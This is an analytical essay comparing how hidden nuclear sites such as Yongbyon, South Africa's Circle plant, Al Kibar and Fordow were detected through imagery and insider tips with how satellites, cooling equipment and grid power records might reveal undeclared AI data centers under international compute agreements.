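Satellite images showed no change to the building as of June 2009, according to *North Korea from 30,000 feet* (Milonopoulos, Hecker and Carlin, 2012). By November 2009 they showed crews renovating it, and in September 2010 they showed a bright blue roof over a hall 120 metres long and 15 wide. But the crews worked under existing roofs, so no image showed the layout inside, according to 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021). The plant also did not need a conspicuous new power supply, since 2,000 centrifuges would draw only about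 60 kilowatts, based on scaling down the National Academies' estimate. It stood among buildings that had handled uranium for years.

Outside analysts had a picture of the finished plant before they knew what it was. On 18 November, ISIS's *New Satellite Imagery of Yongbyon Shows Construction Progress* (2010) used a commercial image from 4 November to describe work on a new reactor nearby. Hecker's report came out two days later and identified the blue-roofed building as the plant. The next day, ISIS again released an image from 4 November, this time to point out that building, as Kyodo's *Satellite image shows suspected N. Korean uranium enrichment facility* (2010) reported.

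Many analysts had also expected North Korea's enrichment facility to be underground. "We all thought it would be some secret tunnel under a mountain," Jeffrey Lewis wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *NORK Enrichment Facility* (2010).

Human sources seem to have been no help. North Korea rarely lets its scientists travel, so foreign governments almost never recruit them, according to the Star-Advertiser's *U.S. intelligence failed to foresee North Korea's nuclear strides*. A. Q. Khan, whose network had sold North Korea centrifuge technology, claimed that the country already had such an enrichment plant in 2002. Lewis thinks that this was false, and that Washington's response to the possibility of one set off the collapse of the 1994 agreement.

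A commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center denies that the 2010 revelation was an intelligence failure, because analysts had predicted for a decade that North Korea would enrich uranium. They were right about the program, but as far as the public record shows, they had not found the plant, which Hecker himself called "undetected." The plant became known about 19 months after work began, and only because North Korea chose to show it to a visitor. Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy, had heard about it at Yongbyon earlier that month. Foreign ministry officials were surprised that anyone had told him, and he urged them to let inspectors, or at least Hecker, see it.

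The visit also led Milonopoulos and colleagues to infer that North Korea must have a pilot enrichment plant somewhere else, which nobody had seen. North Korea had announced in September 2009 that its experimental enrichment had succeeded, but the hall at Yongbyon could not have been ready by then. James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate in February 2011 that other enrichment sites were likely, according to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Judged to Have More Enrichment Sites*.

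Even when analysts know what the Yongbyon hall is, they cannot tell from above how much uranium it makes. Melting snow on the roof suggests that the plant has run at times. But if it had run at full capacity from 2012, trucks should have moved 300 to 400 large cylinders of uranium gas, and 38 North found no sign of any in its images. The plant may have run well below capacity, or the satellites may have missed the deliveries.

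Analysts now face a similar problem 1.8 kilometres to the north, where North Korea began another building in December 2024. Many observers believe that it is an enrichment plant. The main argument is that it resembles a building at Kangson, near Pyongyang. The new building measures 120 by 48 metres and the one at Kangson 115 by 52 metres, and both have similar power and cooling equipment. But no inspector has been inside Kangson either, so if analysts have misjudged it, the comparison will mislead them about the new building too. That mistake became less likely in 2024, when North Korea published photographs of Kim Jong Un among centrifuges in a hall that the IAEA thought consistent with Kangson. Beyond Parallel's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026) still advises caution, and cites Kumchang-ri as the reason.

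### South Africa's weapons plant

South Africa hid its nuclear weapons work more carefully after its Kalahari test site was exposed in 1977. The government blamed its nuclear scientists for poor security and gave the work to Armscor, the state arms company. In 1980 Armscor built a new plant, Circle, a few kilometers from the Pelindaba nuclear center near Pretoria. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020), by an American weapons engineer who examined the program for the IAEA in 1993, describes how the plant stayed hidden.

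Circle stood in a hollow in the middle of a large testing ground for vehicles, which gave the area an obvious and noisy purpose. Managers wanted the plant to look like a storage building, so employees parked under cover and the managers refused their request for a volleyball court. The staff tracked foreign satellites and tried not to work outdoors when one was due overhead.

People on the ground would have seen little more. The sign at the turn-off read only "Workshop," according to David Albright's account for ISIS, and a bank of earth screened the building from a nearby road. Trucks took uranium scrap away at night. Inside, 8,000 square metres of floor space held a vault, furnaces for casting uranium and cells for testing propellant. Workers there made at most one or two weapons a year. By the end of 1989 South Africa had six complete devices and parts of a seventh.

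The program had only about 100 employees in the early 1980s. Tielman de Waal of Armscor said that of all the people who worked on it over the years, "not a single one said a word" (Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*). He could not have known that for certain, but no employee is publicly known to have exposed Circle.

In September 1976, before Circle existed, a CIA weekly report noted that a division director at South Africa's Atomic Energy Board had said the country would have to make an atom bomb. According to Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*, the agency saw no convincing evidence of a weapons program and suggested that such remarks might be meant for foreign audiences. But South Africa's prime minister had approved the development of a nuclear explosive two years earlier, and in 1976 the country's engineers tested a full-scale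 model with natural uranium. Analysts had set aside a correct warning, whereas many people believed Hamza's incorrect one about Iraq.

By the 1980s most analysts assumed that South Africa had a weapons program. The country had announced its enrichment plant in 1970, refused to let the IAEA inspect it, and then dug test shafts. Outsiders missed the weapons factory, Circle, and its progress. The documents Richelson collected show that American agencies did not know how far work on a bomb had progressed, even after South Africa had begun making weapons. Albright calls Circle "essentially invisible to prying intelligence," though records that are still secret could show that someone had noticed it.

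American officials may also have raised a false alarm because they did not know how much enriched uranium South Africa could make. In September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash over the South Atlantic that looked like a nuclear test, and officials in Washington thought South Africa was most likely responsible. Kelley argues that South Africa could not have carried out a test, because impurities had shut down its enrichment plant that year and it did not have enough enriched uranium. Nobody has conclusively explained the flash.

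South Africa's secret weapons program came to light through its uranium. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the weapons dismantled in February 1990. Workers melted down the cores, then cleaned Circle, even removing walls and digging up the concrete floor, so that the government could deny the program had existed. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 with no duty to reveal past weapons work, so Circle was never an undeclared site in the strict sense. But the country did have to declare its nuclear material. When IAEA inspectors arrived that November, they found a large stock of weapons-grade uranium metal and soon suspected it had come from weapons. Western intelligence also directed them to a building at Pelindaba where scientists had tested a bomb's uranium core.

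News of the stockpile leaked, and the African National Congress, then the main opposition movement, accused the government of hiding more. De Klerk admitted the program to parliament on 24 March 1993. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993) described the admission as an attempt to end the scrutiny. By the time he spoke, the weapons no longer existed, and almost twelve years had passed since Circle opened.

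South Africa let the IAEA visit nearly every place it asked to see. According to Kelley, the agency later lost or destroyed most of its detailed records of those visits. The account of how Circle escaped notice therefore comes largely from the people who hid it and from Kelley's memory.

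## How well the claim fits the cases

The claim that imagery mostly confirms what insiders first reveal could mean that insiders are the first to tell the public about a site, establish what it is for, or raise suspicion about it. The public record is good enough to test all three versions in ten cases.

One of the ten is an enrichment plant that Argentina secretly began building near Pilcaniyeu, Patagonia, in 1978. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a study of how American, British and West German intelligence judged the Indian and Argentine nuclear programs, reports that only about a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project. A former Argentine official says that the American embassy's nuclear attaché asked to inspect the site because of satellite images, and that the Argentines camouflaged everything and staged a false visit. A CIA paper from 1985 claims that the United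 States had known of the plant since 1981, but earlier American assessments do not mention it.

| Site | Construction began | First cue | Identification | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona, Israel | 1958 | 1958: U-2 pictures, if two analysts remember correctly; otherwise 1960: an oil executive's gossip | By 1959: U-2 pictures, if they remember correctly; otherwise 1960: the gossip, then a visiting engineer | December 1960: newspapers, then Israel |
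| Kalahari test site, South Africa | Unknown | Mid-1977: Soviet satellite pictures, possibly after a spy's tip | August 1977: Soviet, then American satellite pictures | August 1977: the Soviet government |
| Pilcaniyeu, Argentina | 1978 | Date unknown: satellite pictures, by one official's account | Unknown | November 1983: Argentina |
| Circle, South Africa | 1980 | Unknown; inspectors suspected past weapons work from late 1991 | Unknown before South Africa's admission | March 1993: South Africa |
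| Yongbyon reactor, North Korea | Early 1980s | About 1982: satellite pictures | By about 1984: satellite pictures | Late 1980s: press reports |
| Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, Iraq | From 1987 | Date unknown: imagery of Tarmiya, which analysts misread | May–June 1991: a defector, with help from inspectors' photographs | June 1991: press leaks; July 1991: Iraq |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | About the end of 2001: imagery and purchasing records, possibly an informant | Inside governments: unknown. In public, December 2002: imagery and unnamed sources | Mid-2002: the United States, to the IAEA; August 2002: an exile group, to the public |
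| Al Kibar, Syria | 2001 | 2005: an unnamed source for the region, then satellite pictures | Spring 2007: photographs from inside, probably stolen | September 2007: Israel's air strike; April 2008: American officials |
| Fordow, Iran | By 2004, possibly 2002 | 2006: an anti-aircraft battery, presumably in satellite pictures | 2008–09: reportedly a British spy, then evidence that remains secret | September 2009: Iran, then three Western governments |
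| Yongbyon centrifuge hall, North Korea | April 2009 | November 2010: North Korean officials | November 2010: an invited American scientist | November 2010: the scientist's report |

The table omits Kumchang-ri because it was a false alarm, and it omits Pickaxe Mountain because nobody outside Iran has established what the site is for.

### The three readings

The rule does badly as a claim about who tells the public. An exile group announced Natanz, and leaks of what an Iraqi defector had said reached newspapers a few weeks before Iraq's own declaration. In the other eight cases, the public first heard from a government, a newspaper or an invited visitor. Often the owner chose to reveal the site. Argentina, South Africa and North Korea revealed plants that nobody else is publicly known to have exposed, and Libya also announced its own secret weapons program (Roberts 2012, *How Well Will the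 IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*). The rule may sound right because Natanz is the most famous of these disclosures.

The rule fits identification better, at least for plants whose working parts were under a roof. A defector explained the Iraqi plants, a spy apparently explained Fordow, photographs of the interior settled what Al Kibar was, and a visitor discovered the centrifuge hall at Yongbyon by looking through a window. Only the defector and the spy were human sources in the usual sense, since Israeli agents probably stole the photographs and North Korea chose its visitor. But all four identifications required information from inside. Analysts identified the Yongbyon reactor and the Kalahari site, whose revealing features were outdoors, from above. Natanz falls in between, because its builders left the halls uncovered long enough for a satellite to photograph them.

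No case clearly supports the rule as a claim about what first raises suspicion. Imagery supplied the cue at the Yongbyon reactor and probably at Fordow, but analysts were seldom looking at random. Yongbyon already had a research reactor, and American agencies were searching for a second Iranian enrichment plant when they noticed the battery at Fordow. At Al Kibar, years of dealings with North Koreans had made analysts suspicious before they knew where to look. In Arms Control Wonk, Jeffrey Lewis wondered whether a Syrian review of the affair might conclude that North Korean help had exposed the project.

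This last verdict is also the least secure, because an informant could be behind several of the entries that now credit a satellite.

### Why a picture is worth more after a tip

Suppose analysts have to search 50,000 buildings for one secret site. Their method flags 90 percent of real sites and wrongly flags 1 percent of other buildings. (All these numbers are invented.) The expected number of false alarms is:

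49,999 × 0.01 ≈ 500

The method has a 0.9 chance of flagging the real site, so the chance that any one flagged building is the site is:

0.9 / (0.9 + 500) ≈ 0.002, or 0.2 percent

Now suppose a tip narrows the search to 20 buildings, one of which is the site. The 19 innocent buildings produce 19 × 0.01 = 0.19 false alarms on average, and the chance becomes:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.19) ≈ 0.83, or 83 percent

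The method works equally well in both searches. A flag multiplies the odds that a building is the site by 0.90/0.01, or 90. The tip raises the odds by a factor of about 2,600, from 1:49,999 to 1:19, before anyone looks at a picture. But the tip alone leaves each building with only a 5 percent chance of being the site, so the searchers need both the tip and the imagery.

In this arithmetic, the tip need not come from a person. A shipping record that pointed to the same 20 buildings would work just as well. So would more sensors, if their mistakes were unrelated. In a search of all 50,000 buildings, if a second method with the same error rates flagged the same building as the first, the chance that it was the real site would rise from 0.2 percent to about 14 percent. If a third method also flagged it, the chance would rise to about 94 percent. However, all three methods would flag the real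 site only 73 percent of the time.

The calculation is wrong if the tip is false. Even if the site is somewhere else, the method has about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of flagging at least one of the 20 buildings. Searchers who trusted the tip would think a flagged building had an 83 percent chance of being the site when it had none. They would also have stopped looking at the other 49,980 buildings.

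Most tips are neither certain nor worthless. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that statements to which they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 58 percent of the time. The study tested officials' judgments and not informants' reports, but 58 percent will serve as an example. If a tip has that chance of being right, each of the 20 buildings starts at 0.58/20, or 2.9 percent, and a flag raises this to:

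(0.029 × 0.9) / (0.029 × 0.9 + 0.971 × 0.01) ≈ 0.73

Even if a tip has only a one in ten chance of being right, a flagged building has a 31 percent chance of being the site. An unreliable tip is well worth checking, as long as the pictures are an independent test of it.

A shared error removes that independence. If an exile picked the 20 buildings from commercial satellite pictures because they had fences and fresh digging, and the analysts' method flags buildings for the same two features, it will also flag many buildings that aren't the site. If it flags half of them, a flagged building's chance of being the site falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 9.5), or about 9 percent, even if the site is among the 20. If it flags 90 percent of them, the chance is 5 percent, the same as before the analysts looked. The analysts would believe they had confirmed the exile's claim when they had only repeated his reasoning.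 Something similar happened over Iraq in 2002, when exiles' stories and pictures of new roofs both seemed convincing because of a program that had ended in 1991.

Inspectors who audit declared nuclear material face the same problem. Roberts says the IAEA accepts a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent. At that rate, checking each of the 1,125 facilities it safeguarded in 2012 once would produce about 56 false alarms even if every operator were honest. A threshold that produced fewer false alarms would miss more real diversions. The National Academies give the example of a country with 100 tons of material that inspectors can estimate to within 2 tons. If the country hides 0.4 tons, it has a 94 percent chance of escaping statistical detection. When material appears to be missing, inspectors should be more suspicious if they already have other reasons to suspect the country of cheating.

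### What is missing from the record

All ten cases became known because somebody found the site or its owner admitted to it. If Argentina, South Africa and North Korea had kept quiet about their three plants, the table might have only seven rows, and outsiders would seem to have found every secret site. The plants most likely to be missing from the table are small centrifuge plants and workshops in ordinary buildings, which are also the hardest to identify from above. Any count of successes therefore probably overstates how well imagery works, though it also leaves out plants whose staff never talked.

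There are also few known violators. By 2022 the IAEA had formally reported six states for breaking their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria, according to VCDNP (2022), a research center in Vienna. Inspectors had been studying Iran for years, but the records that Israel took from Tehran in 2018 identified facilities the IAEA had not known about, according to FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that campaigns for a harder line on Iran.

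Governments also withhold much of what they know. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to expose another country's violations but hold back because disclosure could reveal their sources and methods. International bodies can ease the problem if they can receive intelligence, act on it and keep it secret. But when the IAEA does this well, the public may never learn who supplied the lead.

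Those who do speak often have reasons to claim credit or shift blame, as the exiles, the CIA and Iranian officials all had over Natanz. Roberts writes that the exile group provided the initial evidence on Iran, while Lewis (2007) gives priority to American imagery and purchasing records. A researcher counting cases would credit Natanz to human sources or to technical means depending on which account they had read.

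### What larger studies have found

Several researchers have tried to measure how well intelligence agencies judge nuclear programs. Most scored written estimates of a country's intentions or progress rather than the agencies' success at finding hidden plants.

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) scored American estimates of whether other countries were seeking, or would seek, nuclear weapons. He found that close to 80 percent of the testable estimates made between 1957 and 1966 were correct, meaning that analysts gave an event more than even odds and it happened, or less than even odds and it did not. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* lists 199 testable estimates and leaves out 54 others that were too vague to score. Accuracy rose from 39 percent in 1957 to 56 percent in 1958 and 92 percent in 1960. In the first two years, analysts wrongly expected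 many American allies to want the bomb. Outcomes they treated as certain occurred in only 6 of 14 cases in those years, compared with 29 of 31 from 1960 to 1966.

Miller thinks the improvement did not come from Corona, the first US photographic reconnaissance satellites, which were introduced in mid-1959. The estimates that improved were mostly about European allies and Japan, while Corona concentrated on the nuclear programs of China, India, Israel, Taiwan and North Korea. Analysts had assessed only two of those five both before and after 1958, and their estimates got better on China and worse on Israel. Miller concludes that analysts learned from their early mistakes. His explanation is plausible, but the total gives extra weight to a few countries that analysts assessed repeatedly, such as West Germany and Japan, with 20 estimates each.

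Analysts who knew about a reactor could still misjudge a country's plans for a bomb. A 1964 American estimate, published by Burr (2012), correctly gave India a better than even chance of deciding to build one. In it, analysts also judged that Israel's leaders had probably not yet decided, almost four years after Dimona had become public knowledge.

Alex Bollfrass compared American, British, and East and West German estimates from the Cold War and reports even better results in Good Authority. By his count, the American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time and the continental European ones only half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. Estimates were more accurate when IAEA inspections were stricter and less accurate when countries relied heavily on imports. The import finding is surprising, because foreign orders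 leave records that analysts can trace.

*Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on 16 of the 25 states thought to have sought nuclear weapons, reached the opposite conclusion about errors. It found that the United States had overestimated programs much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right, mainly for policy reasons. The two studies seem to count different things. Bollfrass counted individual estimates, so a long run of correct reports on one country would raise his total of correct estimates. The conference paper judged each state's program. Neither result reliably predicts whether analysts will overestimate or underestimate the next program.

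An assessment can also score well but miss a site completely. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* rates the British assessments of Argentina in 1979 and 1980 as fair and accurate about the government's intentions, but the British did not know that Argentina was building an enrichment plant. The same study found that more information about intentions did not in itself make assessments more accurate. West German intelligence had detailed technical knowledge of India's program, as well as human sources, but it offered so little analysis that it made few claims that could be wrong.

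Roberts asked who detected the violations in Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya, which is closer to the question of finding sites. He credits the IAEA with detecting only North Korea's, where American satellite images supported its inspectors.

### A model of concealment and detection

Allison and Herzog have built a mathematical model of how this balance might change as AI and other new technology make secret programs easier to run. They give the ability to conceal a score that starts at 20 and can grow to 120, and the ability to detect a score that starts at 50. The gap is concealment minus detection, so it starts at −30. The chance that outsiders detect an attempt to build a weapon is:

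0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

(The article also prints an earlier version of the formula with the sign reversed, but the version used here matches the article's argument.) When the two scores are equal, the chance is 55 percent. As the concealment score rises relative to the other, the chance falls towards 10 percent but never below it.

The model assumes that concealment improves smoothly, because companies develop the technology for other purposes, while detection improves in occasional jumps, because governments act after a crisis. In the ordinary case, detection gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. In a "moonshot" case it gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, and also becomes more sensitive to the gap. Attempts to build a weapon in secret begin at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. An "opportunism" setting raises that rate up to fourfold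 once concealment is far ahead. The results are the chances of at least one undetected attempt within ten years:

| Concealment at first doubles every | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well unless concealment improves very fast. If it does, they argue, governments would do better to restrict the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. They present the model as a way to organize the argument, not as a forecast, which is wise because its starting points favor detection. At a gap of −30, the formula gives a chance of detection above 99.99 percent. Allison and Herzog base the formula's scale on the IAEA's goal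 of a 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, and they assume that secret enrichment plants are about as easy to detect as such diversions. But the centrifuge hall at Yongbyon went unnoticed for 19 months, and Circle for more than a decade.

Like the table of ten cases, the attempt rate counts only attempts that were discovered. To check the rate, Allison and Herzog count four secret programs that outsiders have uncovered since 1991, then drop two that began before that year. That leaves two in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year. If outsiders missed half of all attempts, the true rate would be twice as high, and the 16 percent in the table would become about 29 percent.

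The model also combines satellites, informants, intercepts and inspections into a single detection score, so it cannot show which matters most. Human sources might fit best in the 10 percent minimum, because an employee may talk no matter how well the building is disguised. That minimum matters most when concealment improves fastest. If the minimum were 50 percent, the 33 percent in the last row would fall to about 20 percent. But Allison and Herzog expect AI to replace some of the specialists that a secret program now needs, which would leave fewer people who could reveal it.

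## What overhead imagery can show of a hidden AI data center

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of specialized chips that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. Analysts measure its size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Several groups have proposed international agreements that would ban or license the training of AI models above a certain amount of computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and argues that inspectors could monitor known data centers and could track new chips from the factory, because few companies can make them. Finding existing chips in undeclared data centers would be harder. If inspectors couldn't find them, an agreement would cover only the computing that its members chose to reveal, much as IAEA safeguards before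 1991 covered only declared nuclear material.

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, which makes a large data center more conspicuous than a centrifuge plant. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s would need about 10 megawatts and 2,000 square metres of floor space. The centrifuge plant in the National Academies' estimate uses less than a thirtieth of that power and has five times the floor space. The largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 megawatts for its computers alone, which is four times the heat output of a reactor that makes plutonium for ten weapons a year.

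### How Epoch AI finds and measures data centers

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public database of large AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, researchers find candidates mainly in company announcements, news reports, other databases, social media posts and their own earlier list of computing clusters. They check each candidate in satellite pictures. For example, the New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. After learning that some were in Madison County, they searched images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site they had studied in Indiana. American analysts found Al Kibar in much the same way, by searching pictures of a region that another source had pointed to.

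Sometimes a candidate site turns up in the imagery itself. While looking for one of Meta's buildings in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers found Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about. But they were looking there because they already knew Meta was in the park.

Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Permits provide a separate check in the United States, where data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators. The paperwork may give each generator's capacity, the number of buildings and the owner's name.

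The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the site's size. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team concentrates on cooling because it is a good guide to power consumption, from which they can estimate computing and cost. They count the cooling units, measure the fans, and calculate:

power for the computers = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

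The allowance for overhead covers heat from lighting and power supplies. Imagery of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed a flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons a minute carries away 4,396 watts, so the permitted flow is equivalent to 211.7 megawatts.

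Most estimates are less exact. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. It expects 80 percent of its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The researchers must also identify the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. They also usually have to infer which chips are inside from what the owner is thought to have bought.

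Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By late November 2026, the database covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computer power. On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure was between 30 and 79 percent.

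### Why public sites are a weak test

Epoch AI usually starts with a written or spoken lead and then checks it against imagery, as in the nuclear cases. But few of its leads are secret. Owners issue press releases, apply for permits and sometimes boast about their chips online, so a journalist or a public database can provide the kind of lead that a defector provided in Iraq. A government that wanted to hide a data center would publish none of this.

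The 46 percent is therefore not a detection rate for hidden sites, and the other 54 percent is not hidden. Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and prioritizes the largest. It acknowledges that many data centers under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant share of the total. Some are so obscure that no news report or database mentions them.

The method works outside the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of computer power, but it relied on company disclosures as well as pictures.

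### Ajman and Memphis

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, tests how much imagery adds when a data center's location is already public. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, had also worked on Epoch AI's database.

The first of its two sites is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 15 October 2024, the data center company Khazna announced that it had broken ground there on a 100-megawatt data center with 20 halls. A free satellite picture from the previous day shows disturbed earth inside a marked perimeter, so the announcement was accurate. A picture from May shows fenced construction yards on the site five months before the company confirmed what it was building, but an analyst who saw it then would have had no particular reason to think of a data center.

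Khazna's later claims were less reliable. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but a picture from 3 April shows that builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in August. FAS acknowledges that the company may have meant something else by the phrase. Khazna had also originally promised that the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the end of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the pictures much better. Imagery is good for checking dated claims about a known building.

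The second site is Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI built to hold 200,000 chips. Satellite pictures show three substations. The local utility had listed one at 150 megawatts, and another was about the same size, so an analyst could infer that it had the same capacity. The utility's plans for a further 150 megawatts supported that inference.

The gas turbines at Memphis are the study's closest example of a hidden facility. According to FAS, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but by April 2025 pictures showed 35. FAS credits overhead imagery with the discovery. The picture it reproduces, from 31 March, was taken from an aircraft, not a satellite. SouthWings, a group of volunteer pilots, made the flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group.

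FAS also says that someone commissioned the flight specifically for this purpose. That person must already have had a reason to look at the turbines, which FAS does not explain. It could have come from a neighbor, a worker or an earlier picture. The flight documented how many turbines there were, but it does not establish who first noticed them. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite picture from October shows 12.

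FAS thinks a satellite could have counted the turbines too. But it considers ordinary satellite imagery poorly suited to finding data centers without other leads. Their buildings may look too generic, their cooling and power equipment differs between companies and countries, and smaller ones may occupy part of an existing building. Imagery is more useful during construction. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of computer racks the builders plan to install, just as Natanz was easiest to measure while its halls were uncovered.

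Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellites can tell an AI data center from any other kind, or always tell a data center from other industrial buildings. They suggest infrared images as a further check, because a data center whose chips run constantly may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. A commercial infrared satellite launched in March 2026 can show details as small as 3.5 metres. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect overhead images to help most when inspectors can visit the suspect sites.

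### The ten-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites would miss a data center smaller than about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. This threshold depends mainly on cooling. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Among American commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres, 43 percent have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. A large array of towers beside a building of 2,000 square metres is therefore suspicious.

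| Size in H100s | Power | What a satellite can see of the cooling | Data centers of at least this power worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for so small a building | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Between the figures above and below |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatt | Nothing distinctive | 10,000–30,000 |

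The main test of this limit is a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 for telling data centers from other buildings. It identified every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

That is weak evidence for a precise limit. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the total size of the sample, so a reader cannot tell how much the perfect score means. Suppose the sample included ten data centers above 10 megawatts. A classifier that finds only 74 percent of such sites would still find all ten about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Among the small sites, a classifier that finds half would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The largest site the actual classifier missed had 3.2 megawatts, so the sample contains nothing between that and 10 megawatts, and the true limit could be anywhere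 in that range.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies, or researchers who put in more effort, might find smaller sites. They also give no false-alarm rate. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, inspectors would have 59,000 buildings to rule out.

Some large data centers may also lack the main clue, which is visible cooling equipment. Amazon isn't trying to hide its data centers, but its standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, according to Epoch AI. One of these buildings can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

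All these limits assume that nobody has deliberately hidden the site. If somebody has, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not fully rule out a data center of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Their judgment does not rest on an experiment, and they describe the uncertainty as large. The nuclear record supports their caution. Analysts recognized the reactor at Yongbyon, which North Korea built in the open, but not the one at Al Kibar, which Syria had disguised. Clymer's perfect score above 10 megawatts is closer to the Yongbyon case.

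Counting chips gives a different kind of upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough and very loose limit, because even the most powerful site in Epoch AI's database, xAI's second Colossus data center, has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s.

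The satellite limit is also hard to apply to an agreement, because satellite images show the effects of power use, while the agreement would restrict computing. How much computing a given amount of power supports depends on the chips. By Epoch AI's figures, the computers at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia use about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, and those at the second Colossus use about 0.85. Ten megawatts would therefore supply about 4,800 H100-equivalents at the Huawei site's rate and about 11,800 at the second Colossus's. As chips become more efficient, a site just below the satellite limit will be able to do more computing.

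How much that matters depends on what the agreement forbids. The strictest limits in the proposals range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for one training run. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes that each H100 performs about 8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 of them would need four years to reach 10²⁷ but only about two weeks to reach 10²⁵. A 10-megawatt detection limit might therefore be enough for the loosest proposals, but under the stricter ones, sites too small to detect could quickly exceed the training limit.

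### Finding small sites in electricity records

Parshall asks whether records from the American electricity grid would reveal much smaller sites, without informants or overhead imagery. One draft agreement would require registration only above 16 H100-equivalents, so a developer might divide a large training run among many sites of that size.

Sixteen H100s and their servers use about 16 kilowatts. Cooling brings the total to about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 average American households use, so a site this size would stand out on a home's meter. It would also be large for a business, since only about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts.

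The daily pattern narrows the search further. Parshall divides each building's average load by its peak load. Most businesses close at night and score about 0.5, while a site that trains AI around the clock would score close to 1. In a sample of 796 measured buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts, only 6 scored above 0.9 in a typical month. In a computer model of the whole country, about 7 or 8 out of 492,000 did.

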